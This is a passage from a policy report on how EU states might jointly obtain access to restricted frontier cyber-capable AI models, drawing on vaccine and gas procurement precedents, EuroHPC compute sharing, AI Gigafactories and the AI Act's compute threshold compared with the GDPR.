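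On this view, sharing a model would be almost as sensitive as sharing intelligence. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in an enemy's software may want to exploit it secretly, while its partners may want the manufacturer to fix it. Each additional user also makes a leak more likely. Article 4(2) gives a government legal grounds to resist sharing when its own security operations are at stake.

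The opposing view is that national control cannot contain risks that cross borders. Polish and Spanish hospitals often run the same software, so a criminal who finds a flaw in it can attack both. Secrecy may also protect less than governments hope. The German Marshall Fund reports that Anthropic found every model it tested could reproduce the exploit that led to the US restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not uniquely dangerous, but if the finding is right, keeping one model secret would not have kept that technique from attackers.

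The cross-border argument is convincing for supervising commercial models. If each state could exempt a developer by calling its model a security asset, the least cautious government would expose all the others to danger. But the argument does not give any state a right to another's intelligence tools, because a danger can affect all 27 states without giving the EU power over how each spy agency responds. The French council still wants European countries to coordinate frontier research and set aside part of their public compute for it.

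The EU's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows that governments can share a security asset if each keeps control of its own use. Its encrypted service for governments is designed to keep working when someone tries to jam ordinary signals. Each member state decides whether to use the service and which of its agencies may access it. States could run a jointly owned AI model in a similar way, with a separate secure copy for each government, so that none had to show the others its questions or results.

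## Can states obtain access to restricted models together?

States can obtain access to a restricted model together. The EU did so in September 2026, when ENISA began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The process took about five months, and for 18 days in June a US order barred foreigners from the model. Buying jointly may shorten such talks, but states still cannot buy access that the seller's government has forbidden.

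### From April to September

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing. By early June, the partners included about 40 vetted US companies, some government bodies and, more recently, UK financial institutions, according to The Next Web. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had also tried the model.

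The European Commission began talks with Anthropic soon after the announcement, but four or five meetings produced no agreement. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models. Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to press Anthropic, and by 2 June the company had offered access for ENISA. MLex's *EU cybersecurity agency set to get access to Anthropic’s AI model* reports that Anthropic made this offer to the Commission, not to ENISA.

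ENISA still could not use the model. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides had to agree on how the agency would keep its access secure. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. Some of the delay therefore came from European preparations rather than Anthropic's reluctance.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

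A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new frontier model releases.

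G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France while the order was in force. They discussed exempting allied countries as "trusted partners" to restore their access, according to a brief news item by the training company Enterprise DNA. The US government ended the order for everyone about two weeks later, and the talks do not appear to have produced a lasting scheme.

The US government had already relaxed the order for some users, and on 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations. DW reported that more than 100 companies and institutions had access and that the government had not disclosed how it would vet them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had also received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

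The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected partners, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was working with the US government to add more. ENISA's chances of getting access may therefore have depended partly on the US government even after the controls ended.

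Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

Contrary to this timeline, Euronews (2026) reported in July that ENISA and other European authorities had already gained restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. It may have meant the agreement in principle from June, or an earlier version of the model. The September date is more reliable for Mythos 5 because it comes from the Commission.

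### Who negotiated, and who can use the model?

The Commission led the talks for most of this period, while ENISA worked out the practical terms and received access. Neither could have demanded access for this purpose. Since 2 August, the AI Act has let the Commission demand access to evaluate a model, but not to obtain it as a tool for finding flaws in European software. The Commission did not need a formal mandate from the member states because it was asking a company for permission, not negotiating a treaty.

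Anthropic granted the access about five weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The company may have wanted a good relationship with an authority that could now fine it. There is no public evidence of a connection, however, and Anthropic declined to comment on the access.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 does not automatically extend to national agencies or banks in the EU, and it is unclear whether any of them could use the model. ENISA could use it to check widely used open-source software and warn all member states of what it finds. But a Spanish bank also runs private software that ENISA normally cannot see. To have that software checked, the bank would have to give ENISA its code or get its own access to the model, as British financial institutions had done by June.

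European access does not appear to have widened by early December. On 1 December the EU's digital ministers discussed the safety of advanced AI in Brussels. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a common position and promote an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had also proposed that independent evaluators work inside frontier laboratories.

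Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Even a well-funded group of governments cannot buy a model that its developer does not offer to anyone. To learn about such a model early, governments would need a right to test it or a promise from the developer to inform them.

### What the Commission's Blueprint would change

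The European Commission responded to the dispute with its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The Commission complains that developers, often outside Europe, decide who may use the strongest models for cyber-defence without explaining their criteria. It accepts that a developer may have good safety reasons for limiting access. But a hospital or power company that does not know the criteria cannot prepare an application that meets them.

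The Commission and ENISA therefore plan to write a European Blueprint for structured access. This would be a guidance document for developers whose models have advanced cyber capabilities. According to the action plan, it should contain:

- criteria for different kinds of users, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers, and a way to identify them;
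- security requirements, so that access does not create undue risk;
- a mechanism to streamline access for eligible users, through which developers could also announce planned programmes early and users could share what they learn;
- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

The Blueprint will not impose new duties on developers, so Anthropic could still turn down every European applicant. The Commission hopes that developers will find it useful because the EU's code of practice already mentions staged access as a way to reduce systemic risk. A developer could perhaps use its compliance with the Blueprint as evidence that it has chosen its customers carefully.

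This could still save time. In June ENISA and Anthropic had to work out security terms for a single agency. If the Blueprint already stated who checks the staff, where they may use the model and what they must log, the next developer could start from that text. This would help most when a company is willing to grant access but does not know which European organisations it can trust.

The contingency measures are harder to design. The action plan says they will define what the EU does if access ends, but it does not describe those actions. ENISA could keep a second model ready, and it already has one from OpenAI. That would help if Anthropic changed its policy, but less if the US government restricted both companies, as it did to different degrees in June. An open model that European organisations run on their own machines would be safer against such an order, even if it found fewer flaws.

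The action plan also proposes a shared platform, run with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, where agencies and companies could test models for cyber-defence. Participants would bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. They would share a secure place to work and some of the results, but a country without access to Mythos 5 would not get it by joining.

The Commission says it will explore funding instruments with the member states, including joint procurement, for broader use of frontier AI, but it has not committed to buying anything. The Blueprint and the testing platform were due in the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published the Blueprint by early December.

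### How the EU bought vaccines together

The EU's strongest precedent for joint buying is its purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. In spring 2020 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands formed their own group to negotiate with manufacturers. Smaller states feared they would have to wait. In June all 27 governments agreed to let the Commission negotiate for them, using the emergency fund based on Article 122 TFEU.

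The agreement barred states from negotiating separately with manufacturers that the Commission was already dealing with. Officials from seven states joined the Commission in the talks, and a steering board with members from all 27 states oversaw the negotiations. A state could opt out of a contract within five working days of learning that the Commission intended to sign it. EU money covered part of the advance payments, while the states ordered and paid for the doses.

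Under the scheme, the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion vaccine doses by November 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors. About 80% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated by the end of that year. Malta and Latvia had access to the same contracts as Germany, which they could hardly have secured alone.

But the EU was slow at first. The auditors found that it had started buying later than the United Kingdom and the United States. AstraZeneca then delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses it had promised the EU for the first quarter of 2021. By the end of March, roughly 46% of people in the United Kingdom had received a first dose, compared with about 12% in the EU. Joint buying does not explain the whole gap, because earlier vaccine approval and the location of factories also contributed.

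The ban on separate talks also had limits. Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines, which the joint contracts did not cover. Germany announced that it had secured 30 million extra doses from BioNTech, even though the Commission was buying the same vaccine. The Commission could criticise such deals, but during a pandemic it would have struggled to make a government give up doses.

The case for banning separate talks is weaker for AI than for vaccines. Vaccine doses were scarce, so a dose for Germany could mean one fewer for Latvia. An AI developer can let both countries use the same model, as long as it has enough processors to serve them. Separate talks could still do harm if a developer played governments off against each other, for instance by offering early access to a country that opposed stricter EU rules. A narrower agreement could require governments to tell each other about their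 terms and never to offer regulatory favours in return for access.

Vaccine contracts also show the danger of ordering too much. Pfizer sued Poland and Hungary over doses they had ordered but no longer wanted. AI models go out of date even faster than vaccines, and a successor to Mythos 5 already existed when ENISA received the model. Governments would do better to buy access to a developer's best available model for a fixed period than to commit to a named version.

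### Why joint gas buying was much looser

The EU also organised joint gas purchases after Russia cut its supplies in 2022, but it did not negotiate a price or sign contracts. A Council regulation of December 2022, again based on Article 122, created the AggregateEU platform. Companies entered how much gas they wanted, the platform added up the demand, and suppliers made offers. Each company then negotiated its own contract with the supplier it was matched with.

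Member states had to make sure that companies requested at least 15% of the gas needed to fill their storage, but no company had to buy. In the first round, in May 2023, companies asked for 11.6 billion cubic metres, suppliers offered 13.4 billion and the platform matched 10.9 billion. Over the whole year it matched more than 42 billion.

These figures are a poor measure of how much gas was bought, because companies did not have to report whether a match had led to a contract. Gas prices were also falling by the time the platform opened. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors could not establish that the platform offered more than existing trading platforms. The EU still made it a permanent, voluntary scheme that year.

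| | Vaccines | Gas | Planned Blueprint for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates? | The Commission, with officials from seven states | Each company | Each user or its agency, with common guidance |
| Are separate talks allowed? | Not with the same manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
| Who has to buy? | States, once a contract binds them | Nobody | Nobody |
| What came of it? | Contracts for up to 4.6 billion doses by November 2021 | Over 42 billion cubic metres matched in 2023, with purchases uncertain | Not yet published, it appears, by early December 2026 |

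The Blueprint resembles the gas platform, AggregateEU, more than the vaccine scheme, since it would help buyers and sellers find each other without committing either side. But AggregateEU matched so much gas because many suppliers competed for customers. A restricted frontier model may have only one or two close substitutes, and its developer might turn down a customer that can easily pay.

### Buying through the Cloud and AI Development Act

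Articles 37 to 40 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act set out rules for common procurement of cloud services. If the Commission bought for many authorities at once, a small ministry could get the terms of a much larger order. The EU's Financial Regulation, revised in 2024, already allows the Commission to buy for member states that ask it to. The proposal would tie such purchases to a policy for the cloud market.

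That policy is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission reports that three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It wants common procurement to support innovation and growth, and to create opportunities, especially for smaller European providers.

A joint purchasing system that rewards European suppliers suits cloud storage better than access to Mythos 5. A ministry that wants European storage has several companies to choose from, and a joint order could help one of them grow. A cyber-defence agency that wants the strongest model for finding software flaws may have to buy from an American company, and favouring European suppliers would not make that company more willing to sell.

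The rules might still cover some access to models, because users reach most frontier models over the internet and an authority could arguably buy this access as a cloud service. The Commission could then negotiate a common price, security terms and a right to switch providers. But the contract would cover only what the developer chose to offer. A separate clause on restricted models, with criteria taken from the Blueprint, would make the proposal more useful for agencies such as ENISA.

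None of this is law yet. Ministers discussed the proposal on 1 December. Afterwards, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen welcomed their constructive progress and said they broadly agreed on the need for more computing capacity and less dependence, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026).

### Would a bigger buyer have kept its access?

The usual argument for joint buying is that a seller can ignore a small customer more easily than a large one. If each of the 27 EU governments would pay €5 million a year for its cybersecurity agency to use a restricted model, together they could offer €135 million a year. The developer could agree on one set of security terms instead of 27, and a small state such as Latvia would no longer have to get an American company's attention on its own.

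This argument works best when money or paperwork is the obstacle. A developer that restricts a model because it could help criminals will care more about who can use it and how well they protect their accounts than about the size of the order. Adding 26 agencies enlarges the order but also creates more places where an account could leak. A joint buyer therefore needs to offer security as well as money, for example by vetting staff to a common standard and cutting off any agency that breaks the rules.

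A contract with the EU could not have obliged Anthropic to break US law, so even an ideal customer would have lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June. The contract could have secured a refund, a replacement model or help with moving work elsewhere.

The EU has used the same power itself. In January 2021 it began to require authorisation for exports of COVID-19 vaccines. In March Italy, with the Commission's agreement, blocked the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, even though Australia was a friendly country and a reliable buyer with a valid contract with the manufacturer.

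Pooling may help more in talks between governments. The EU could offer the United States a list of vetted European users and agree to report misuse, in return for an exemption from future orders. Such a list might have been useful in June, when Anthropic shut out everyone partly because it could not tell who was foreign. But the order covered all foreigners, so the US government would also have had to agree to treat allies differently.

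There is little evidence that foreign pressure ended the order. The order also cut off American customers, and the Commerce Department lifted it after Anthropic made security commitments. A future order could be narrower. Once developers can check nationality quickly, the US government could block foreigners while Americans keep access, which would remove much of the domestic pressure to lift the order. The partial return of Mythos 5 to US organisations on 26 June came close to this. European governments should therefore not assume that another suspension would end within three weeks.

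### Did countries with their own ties do better?

The United Kingdom is the best example for those who think governments should deal with developers directly. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos before ENISA had any access, and was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. British financial institutions could use Mythos by early June. The EU's common route did not get one agency access to a model until September, and by then the model was no longer the newest.

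The comparison is somewhat unfair because the British institute had already built a team that developers found useful, so Anthropic gained something from working with it. The United Kingdom also has unusually close security ties with the United States. Portugal or Slovakia could not get the same treatment simply by leaving the joint talks. Testing a model before release is also different from using it to protect a bank, so the institute's early access does not show how quickly British agencies could use Mythos in their own work.

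ENISA's experience with OpenAI suggests that a common institution need not be slow to obtain access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By contrast, ENISA received Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic had agreed to the idea of giving it access. ENISA had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to MLex, so it and OpenAI probably did not have to start from scratch.

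This suggests that the speed of access depends more on the relationship with the developer than on the number of states involved. A country can build that relationship alone if it has skilled testers or strong ties with Washington. Most EU members have neither, so a common agency is probably their fastest realistic route, even if it is slower than Britain's.

Close ties to the United States did not protect anyone from its order. The order had no exception for British users, and Anthropic's shutdown cut off customers in London as well as Paris. A close ally might win an exemption from a future order sooner than the EU could, but it would still have to ask the US government for one.

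The two routes can support each other. If France gets a model early, it could share its security terms with ENISA without revealing which flaws its services are looking for. ENISA could then ask the developer for the same terms for agencies in smaller states. A strict ban on separate talks, like the one for vaccines, would prevent France from getting access first and would probably delay access for everyone else.

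## What do European states share when they share compute?

European states mostly share computing time rather than the computers themselves. They do this mainly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the EU created in 2018 to buy and run supercomputers. Each supercomputer is located in one country, which usually keeps a large share of the machine's computing time.

### How EuroHPC divides a machine

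EuroHPC's members are the EU, all 27 member states, several other countries such as Norway and the United Kingdom, and associations of technology companies. The associations only advise. The European Commission represents the EU on the governing board and holds half the votes. On general matters, the states divide the other half equally and a decision needs 75% of the total, so the board cannot act without the Commission, and the Commission needs the support of at least half the states. When the board decides about a particular machine, a state's voting weight depends on how much it is paying towards that machine.

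The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest supercomputers and up to 35% of the purchase price of mid-sized ones. The host country pays the rest, sometimes with partners. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, cost about €500 million. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC owns the largest machines but can transfer them to their hosts after some years.

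The EU and participating countries divide a supercomputer's time according to what each paid. The EU's share of the time matches its share of the cost and cannot exceed half. At LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, EuroHPC allocates half the time, while Finland and its partner countries divide the other half according to what each contributed. According to ENCCS, a Swedish support centre for supercomputer users, EuroHPC's access policy covers only the EU's share. Researchers and companies can apply for time from that share even if their country has not paid for any machine.

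### From a request to an allocation

Suppose a Portuguese start-up wants to adapt an open model to medical Portuguese and needs 40,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of 40,000 hours on one graphics processor. It could use the supercomputer in Barcelona, which BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access* offers free to start-ups and small companies.

The start-up applies online to EuroHPC, not to the Spanish government, and qualifies because it is based in an EU country. It chooses the "Fast Lane", which EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes as open to requests of up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months. EuroHPC handles these requests in order of arrival and promises approval within four working days. The start-up gets its hours from the EU's share of the machine, along with expert support. Spain has no say in this allocation, and EuroHPC has no say in how Spain uses its own share.

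The start-up's 40,000 hours are equivalent to fewer than 20 chips running continuously for three months. Larger projects have to compete for compute. EuroHPC collects their applications twice a month, and review takes about two weeks. In 2025 the largest possible allocation was 2.4 million GPU hours, according to IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). That equals about 270 chips running for a year. Meta used roughly 30 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the ordinary application route could not have provided enough compute to train even a frontier model of that time.

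### AI Factories and Gigafactories

An AI Factory combines a EuroHPC supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it. There are 19, in cities including Barcelona, Bologna, Stuttgart and Poznań. JUPITER, which serves one of them, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip and a common unit for comparing AI hardware.

AI Gigafactories are supposed to be at least three times as large. All 27 governments voted for the January 2026 amendment that lets EuroHPC support Gigafactories, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). Parliament's non-binding version, summarised in the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), defined a Gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, but the call for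 bids accepts 75,000.

That call, set out in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), offers support for seven projects of two sizes. The table gives minimum chip numbers in H100-equivalents.

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening stage | €100 million each | €200 million each |
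| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |
| Power for the computers after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

Participating states must at least match the EU's money, bringing public funding to the €10 billion the Commission advertises. The Commission hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. Only about €1 billion, the EU's contribution to the opening stage, is committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The EU's other €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, which the Council must approve unanimously, so a single government could delay the expansion of all seven sites.

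The Gigafactories also differ from EuroHPC's supercomputers in that private or mixed consortia will build and own them, at an estimated cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and the states will buy computing time there for an initial five years and start paying only once a site works. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a project fails but gives the public buyers less control. If they need one large, undivided block of processors to train a frontier model, the consortium has to provide it only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

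The states share less money than the headline suggests. A government that backs a site on its own territory pays nothing if EuroHPC does not select that site, according to a guide EuroHPC JU published before the call. It may support a winning site elsewhere, but does not have to. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to jointly buy computing time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The Netherlands and Luxembourg have not signed, though both joined the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

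### Why there is still no Gigafactory site

EuroHPC had not selected any sites by early December 2026. Three weeks before the original bid deadline of 12 November, no country had submitted a bid, and the deadline moved to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). On 5 November, the deadline for medium-sized projects moved again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes this extension to member states needing time to finish their budget procedures and commit funds. The deadline for large projects has since moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

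The absence of bids in October does not prove a lack of interest, since consortia often submit complex bids at the last moment. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 locations, although the Commission had expected only four or five. Spain's government has formed a consortium with Catalonia, Telefónica, Banco Santander and others. According to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the November delay "very regrettable" but said the states themselves had asked for it. In Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, Jan Kavalírek of České Radiokomunikace, a prospective Czech bidder, said another unexpected postponement did not look very professional.

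In the autumn, the Commission still expected to award contracts in early 2027. A consortium then has up to 18 months to open its site with a smaller first set of chips, so one that signs in 2027 must open by mid-2029 at the latest.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would add

EuroHPC's ordinary allocations are too small for a frontier model, and the Gigafactories will mainly serve paying customers. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would therefore give certain projects a special claim on public compute. Under Article 8, the European Commission could recognise a project it selects in an open call as a "frontier AI priority project". At least three member states must take part and pool computing time for the project. A European digital infrastructure consortium (a legal form for joint digital projects between states) or another entity eligible for EU funding can run it.

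Article 9 would then require the EU and the member states to allocate enough of their own AI compute to these projects. The EU would have to at least match what the states contribute. Both duties would apply only as far as capacity is available, and the EU would draw its matching contribution from its share of EuroHPC time.

That condition could matter a great deal. If the Commission recognised EFAI and its states contributed the 100 million processor hours a year they are considering, the EU would have to match them with another 100 million. The EU can claim at most half of JUPITER's capacity, or about 105 million hours a year. Matching EFAI in full would use nearly all of the EU's time on its best machine, leaving start-ups and scientists to rely on the others. The EU would more likely match part of the contribution and say that the rest was unavailable.

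Articles 34 to 36 set the terms for EuroCloud, the voluntary federation for lending spare public computing capacity. A lender would have to own the hardware, directly or through a body it controls, and could charge only its costs. The Commission would check the lender's security arrangements first. For example, a Danish tax agency with idle processors between filing seasons could lend them to an Estonian hospital, but an agency that rents its computing from Amazon could not lend that capacity.

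EuroCloud would be of little use for training a frontier model, which needs thousands of fast chips with very fast connections between them. Running a finished model across many places is easier, as long as enough of the machines have suitable chips.

### How much compute is this?

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, compared with roughly 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The large clusters of AI chips it could identify from public information covered only around 10% to 20% of the world total, so the EU's true share could differ noticeably. Epoch AI also counted machines by location, so an American company's data centre in Ireland raises the EU's share without giving any European government the use of it.

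If all seven Gigafactories open at the minimum size, they will have a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents, and 600,000 after expansion. That would be a large increase on JUPITER's 24,000, but frontier companies already operate well beyond the scale of a single Gigafactory. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, a level that a large Gigafactory would reach only after expansion. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, is designed for at least a gigawatt of power, more than six times the 150 MW minimum for a large Gigafactory. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a Gigafactory could exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents with 150 MW, but its competitors would also benefit from those chips.

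A large Gigafactory could still train a powerful model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in theory, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that. Over 90 days, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 30 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. This assumes one project has the whole site for all 90 days. The public buyers will have only part of the site's time, and the consortium's commercial customers will want the rest.

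### Nobody can commandeer a private data centre

All these schemes distribute compute that public bodies own, pay for or agree to lend. No common European body has a general power to inspect what a private data centre is training, cap the number of processors it uses, or allocate its computing time to other users. EuroHPC has no legal rights over compute comparable to those the Euratom treaty created over nuclear fuel.

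The Cloud and AI Development Act would not change this. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and needs, but would give it no power to direct that capacity. Article 26 would let national authorities enter cloud companies' premises and seize information, but only for the system that rates how independent a cloud service is from foreign control. An inspector might find out that a foreign parent company could shut the service down, but could not make the cloud company reserve processors for hospitals.

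Gigafactories are a partial exception because their owners accept conditions in return for public contracts. A Public Governance Body will oversee each site, and major changes of ownership or purpose will need its approval. Customers from outside the EU will also need its approval if their contracts raise security concerns. This screening covers the whole site, including any part that a large American cloud company rents and resells.

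If a foreign firm with ties to a hostile army tried to rent half of a Gigafactory outside Madrid, the Gigafactory's governance body could stop the deal. If the firm tried to rent half of a data centre of the same size nearby that belonged entirely to an American company, EU sanctions or national security law might apply, but no European compute authority could intervene. Even at the Gigafactory, the governance body could not take computing time from one lawful customer and give it to another in an emergency.

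### One laboratory, leverage or an open market?

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" think Europe is spreading its compute across too many sites. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954 because none could afford its machines alone. European AI researchers have called for an equivalent since at least 2018, and some proposals would admit countries outside the EU. The case has grown stronger as training runs have grown, because seven sites with 600,000 chips between them cannot easily train one model together, whereas a single site with the same number could compete with large American ones. Researchers in one place could also share data and failed experiments, which companies keep secret.

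The comparison with CERN has a serious weakness. No company is racing to build a better particle collider, and a collider remains useful for decades. AI chips become outdated within about five years, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each spend more on infrastructure in a year than the €30 billion planned for the Gigafactories. A laboratory that had to wait for governments to agree on each new budget could fall behind before its first model was ready. A narrower task, such as AI safety research, would be more realistic because the laboratory would not need the best model in the world.

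Others would rather make Europe indispensable. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe could also offer sites and electricity to American companies that are short of both, and ask for guaranteed access to chips and models in return. The EU has already tried something similar on a small scale. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help Gigafactories obtain chips.

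But Europe and the United States depend on each other. A data centre in Portugal full of American chips gives the US government leverage over Portugal too, and its American tenant could move to Norway or the Gulf if Europe demanded too much. ASML gives Europe more bargaining power because it has no rival, but its machines contain American parts. Export licences are also a national decision, so the EU would have to persuade the Netherlands to let one of its most valuable companies lose sales for the benefit of all 27 states.

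Advocates of open markets see less need for public compute. They argue that private investors can bear the risk that chips become outdated, and that European companies can rent from whoever offers the best price. They think governments would do more good by speeding up grid connections than by choosing seven Gigafactory projects. The repeated delays to the Gigafactory call support this argument, as does the Gigafactories' reliance on private investors for most of their money.

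An open market is little help when a government forbids the sale. European customers were willing to pay for Fable 5 in June 2026 and still lost access to it. Many European companies also do not want to rely on the market alone. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) fully supports Gigafactories on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, so that European firms do not depend solely on foreign providers. The Forum's members would benefit from subsidised compute, but they would also lose the most if foreign suppliers cut them off.

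The June shutdown is a good reason to keep some compute under public control, but not necessarily to build a European rival to OpenAI. Running an open model as a fallback takes far less compute than training a new one. EuroHPC's machines and EuroCloud could provide some of the compute for a fallback without a new treaty.

A CERN for AI would require much more from governments, because most of them would have to pay for a machine in another country. CERN's members have done this for seventy years. In the Gigafactory scheme, governments have been more willing to compete for a site at home, and under the rules, governments that lose keep their money.

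## How does a general-purpose model differ from personal data as an object of law?

Governments can measure shared compute in chips and hours, but a law on AI models first has to define which models it covers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 covers information about people, whatever technology holds it, while the AI Act's model rules cover a type of technology regardless of its use. Companies therefore come under the two laws, and leave their scope, in different ways, and the EU has to base the laws on different treaty articles.

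### Purpose and capability

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name counts, and so does a customer number or a location record if someone can trace it to a person. The regulation applies when an organisation processes such data, which includes collecting, storing, using and deleting it.

Under the GDPR, whether processing personal data is lawful depends largely on its purpose. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must have a specified purpose and one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract. A hospital may use a patient's address to send appointment letters, but selling the address to a gym would be a new purpose and would normally require the patient's consent.

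A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so lawmakers could not grade it by its use as they did with AI systems. Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products.

The stricter duties therefore depend on what a model can do. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies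 that build on the model.

Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the GDPR and the AI Act also use risk differently. Under the GDPR, risk affects what an organisation has to do, but not whether the law applies. A chess club with a membership list on a laptop is covered even though the risk is low. Under the AI Act, the assessment of risk decides which models fall under the stricter rules.

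Personal data and general-purpose models also leave their legal categories in different ways. If a hospital anonymises its records so thoroughly that nobody could reasonably trace them to patients, the GDPR no longer applies to those records. A developer cannot take its model out of the systemic risk class by adding safeguards, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat as a way to fulfil the duties. The developer can still argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

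### Working out the threshold

A developer cannot fully measure a model's capabilities before the model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. It presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP. For an ordinary language model, this approximation gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

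In 2024 Meta released two versions of its Llama 3.1 model that fall on either side of the threshold. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

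| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

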